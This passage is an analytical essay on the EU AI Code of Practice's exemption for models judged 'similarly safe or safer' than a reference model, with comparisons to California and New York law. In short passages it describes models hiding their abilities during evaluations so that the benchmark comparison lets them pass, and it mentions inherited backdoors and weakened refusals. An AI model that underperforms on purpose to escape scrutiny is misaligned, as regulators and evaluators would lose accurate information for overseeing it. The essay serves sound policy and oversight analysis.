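- it was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report;
- the provider knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safety mitigations and "affordances", such as the tools it can use;
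- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The Code assumes that providers know enough about their own models, but it assumes this about another company's model only if the provider has everything it needs to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights.

The candidate then counts as similarly safe or safer if:

- the provider, after looking for risks, does not reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the candidate could cause the harm;
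- its scores on relevant, up-to-date "light-weight" benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error";
- the provider knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, affordances or mitigations that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

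The provider may disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially raise the risk. It must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, and justify the comparison in the Model Report.

The web edition of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act site has different wording for two of these conditions. It specifies that the benchmarks measure general capabilities and capabilities relevant to the risk, and it omits architecture and affordances from the list of differences. An auditor who relies on either condition should check the Commission's official PDF.

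A reference model can lose its status, for example if someone discovers a serious fault in it. The provider then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete all the parts of the assessment it skipped for the candidate. This rule does not require the provider to withdraw the candidate in the meantime, but another part of the Code requires action if the candidate's own risks prove unacceptable. If the provider deliberately changes the candidate in a way that undermines the case for its safety, it must complete a full assessment before releasing the change.

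### What the benchmark comparison can show

The benchmark comparison is one-sided. An equivalence test would reject a candidate that scored far below the reference, but the Code accepts it, because a less capable model usually gives less help to an attacker. This makes sense for capabilities but not for safety behaviour. A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests can score the same as before in biology and programming and yet be much more dangerous.

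Low scores also help a candidate pass, so a model that hides its abilities during tests has an advantage. The Code requires providers to use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's full abilities and reduce the risk of such deception. But even with access to the weights, Taylor and colleagues' blue team mistook a model that was hiding its abilities for a weak one.

The test's outcome depends heavily on the margin of error, which the Code does not quantify. Suppose a provider compares a candidate with an equally capable model on ten benchmarks. The candidate will score higher on about half of them by chance, and the probability that it scores higher on none is about one in a thousand. Without a margin, an exact copy would therefore usually fail.

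A provider could instead accept any increase that is not statistically significant. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a candidate with a true score of 60% would then pass against a reference with a true score of 50% about six times in ten, if their errors are unrelated. A smaller benchmark would make passing easier. A sounder approach is to test the increase against an equivalence margin fixed in advance. The Code's requirements for a safety margin and rigorous evaluations support this approach but do not explicitly require it.

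### What the provider can skip

A similarly safe candidate is exempt from four requirements:

- testing by independent evaluators before release;
- free access for outside evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safety mitigations;
- a new Model Report every six months for the provider's most capable models, if the candidate qualifies for every identified risk;
- publication of a summary of the Model Report.

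The provider must still look for risks, run the benchmarks, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. Even without the exemptions, providers may reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. The exemptions therefore mostly reduce scrutiny by outsiders, who would be well placed to notice if the two models were less similar than the provider believes.

### The drafts required a family connection

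An earlier version, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), treated modified models separately. It defined a "safely derived model" as one that a developer had made directly from an assessed model, for example by distillation, quantisation or fine-tuning. The provider could reuse the original's risk analysis if the new model scored no higher on general capabilities and raised no new risk scenarios, and if the developer had made no change that would foreseeably add dangerous capabilities, alter relevant tendencies or weaken a safety mitigation.

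Oliver and colleagues explained that they wanted to avoid duplicated work, but an overly broad definition of "similar models" could "open a big loop-hole". The draft also had a "similarly safe or safer" category, which did not require a shared origin but exempted a model only from outside assessment before release. A model in this category could not have additional capabilities, affordances or types of input or output.

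The final text has only the "similarly safe or safer" category, which allows additional features if they don't materially increase the risk. A provider can therefore compare a candidate with an unrelated model if it knows enough about both. Such comparisons call for caution because Chang and colleagues found that even models with the same data and safety training often failed on different jailbreaks when their pretraining seeds differed, a difference that benchmark scores would not reveal.

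### Three candidates

Judging whether a quantised copy, a distilled student or another company's fine-tune meets the conditions depends heavily on knowing how the model was made. Only the benchmark comparison relies entirely on behaviour. The provider can use tests to help judge possible harms and known differences, but also needs information about the weights, the data and the planned release.

A provider that quantises its own model has nearly all of this information. It knows the original weights and the rounding method, and an auditor with both files can repeat the rounding and check that it produces the candidate. The candidate will usually score no higher than the original, so it should pass the benchmark comparison. Rounding could still change which harmful requests the model refuses, so the provider should measure refusals separately. The smaller file may also run on cheaper hardware,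 and if the provider publishes it for download, more people can use it and remove its safeguards. The Code lists scalability and the method of release as possible sources of risk, so a copy with lower scores can still pose a greater risk.

A student distilled from the reference model can pass the benchmark comparison even more easily, because a smaller model is usually less capable than its teacher. Passing does not show that the student makes the same safety decisions, and Hasan's distilled Qwen student sometimes did not. The provider needs records of the teacher and of the student's starting weights to know where to look for differences. Even with complete records, the provider might miss a trait that passed through apparently unrelated data. The Code refers to "known differences", which do not include a trait that nobody has looked for. The duty to do open-ended testing for unexpected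 behaviour reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

Most companies that fine-tune someone else's model never have to make the comparison. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat such a company as the provider of a new model, as a rule of thumb, only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and most fine-tunes take far less.

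A company that claims its model is similarly safe to a reference model must show that it knows enough about the reference. If it fine-tuned the reference through an online service, it does not have the weights and can't rely on the Code's assumption that it knows enough. Even a company that downloaded the weights may lack the original training data or evaluation results. It does know its own fine-tuning data, and access to such data helped Egler and colleagues' auditing agent far more than questioning the models did. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals while leaving benchmark scores unchanged, and the company might not notice unless it tests for this. It could also miss a backdoor that was already in the reference.

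All three cases assume an honest provider. The Code requires a written justification, but the similarity conditions do not require cryptographic proof that the training records are accurate. A malicious provider could give the AI Office a false history together with genuine benchmark scores.

### Is the exemption worth the risk?

The main argument for the rule is that evaluators have limited time. A full assessment of every rounding change or small update would take them away from new models, where they are more likely to find something important. It could also delay a version whose only change is a better safeguard. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, commenting on the third draft, welcomed the effort to avoid duplicated work on derived models.

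The number of models could also grow quickly. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The chairs who drafted the chapter for the European Commission assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the exemption "pretty broad ranging" and presents it as one reason the Code concentrates on frontier models.

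That breadth is also the main objection to the test, because the provider chooses the reference model, selects the benchmarks, decides what margin is negligible and judges whether the known differences matter. If the provider concludes that the models are similar, it no longer needs outside evaluators, who might disagree. The AI Office can read the provider's justification but may have no independent test of the candidate to check it against.

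Developers may also interpret such a rule loosely. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how a company might have written its own policy under the third draft. METR does not present it as an ideal. In the sample policy, the developer may omit "some or all" of its risk procedures after a minor modification if the reasons for accepting the original model "clearly apply" to the new version. Safely derived models are only one example of what this exemption covers.

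The final Code appears to prevent one kind of gradual drift. A new reference model must have completed the full process, and a model that relied on the exemption has skipped parts of it. On this reading, every new version has to be compared with a fully assessed model or one released before July 2025. If each version could serve as the reference for the next, ten increases of one percentage point would add up to ten points without any full assessment.

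The exemption is easiest to defend for a quantised copy made by the reference's own provider. It is harder to justify for a distilled student, and hardest for an unrelated model that merely has lower scores. A reasonable compromise would let outside evaluators check the claim of similarity by comparing safety decisions and inspecting the training records, without repeating the whole assessment. The drafting chairs recommended that the Commission review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and that the AI Office issue guidance in between. Either a review or new guidance could add such a check and set a numerical margin.

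### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has no comparable exemption based on a reference model. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not specify how large a modification has to be, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. A quantised copy or a fine-tune therefore needs a new report only if the change is substantial, and the law prescribes no benchmark comparison for deciding this.

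SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including those for later fine-tuning. It does not mention distillation, so a student model trained with much less computing power would probably fall outside the definition, no matter how closely it resembled its teacher.

The RAISE Act, as New York's governor signed it in December 2025, counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the computing power to produce it cost more than $5 million. This definition depends on how a developer made the model, so low benchmark scores would not exempt a distilled model. The governor signed the Act after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so the distillation clause may not apply in its original form.
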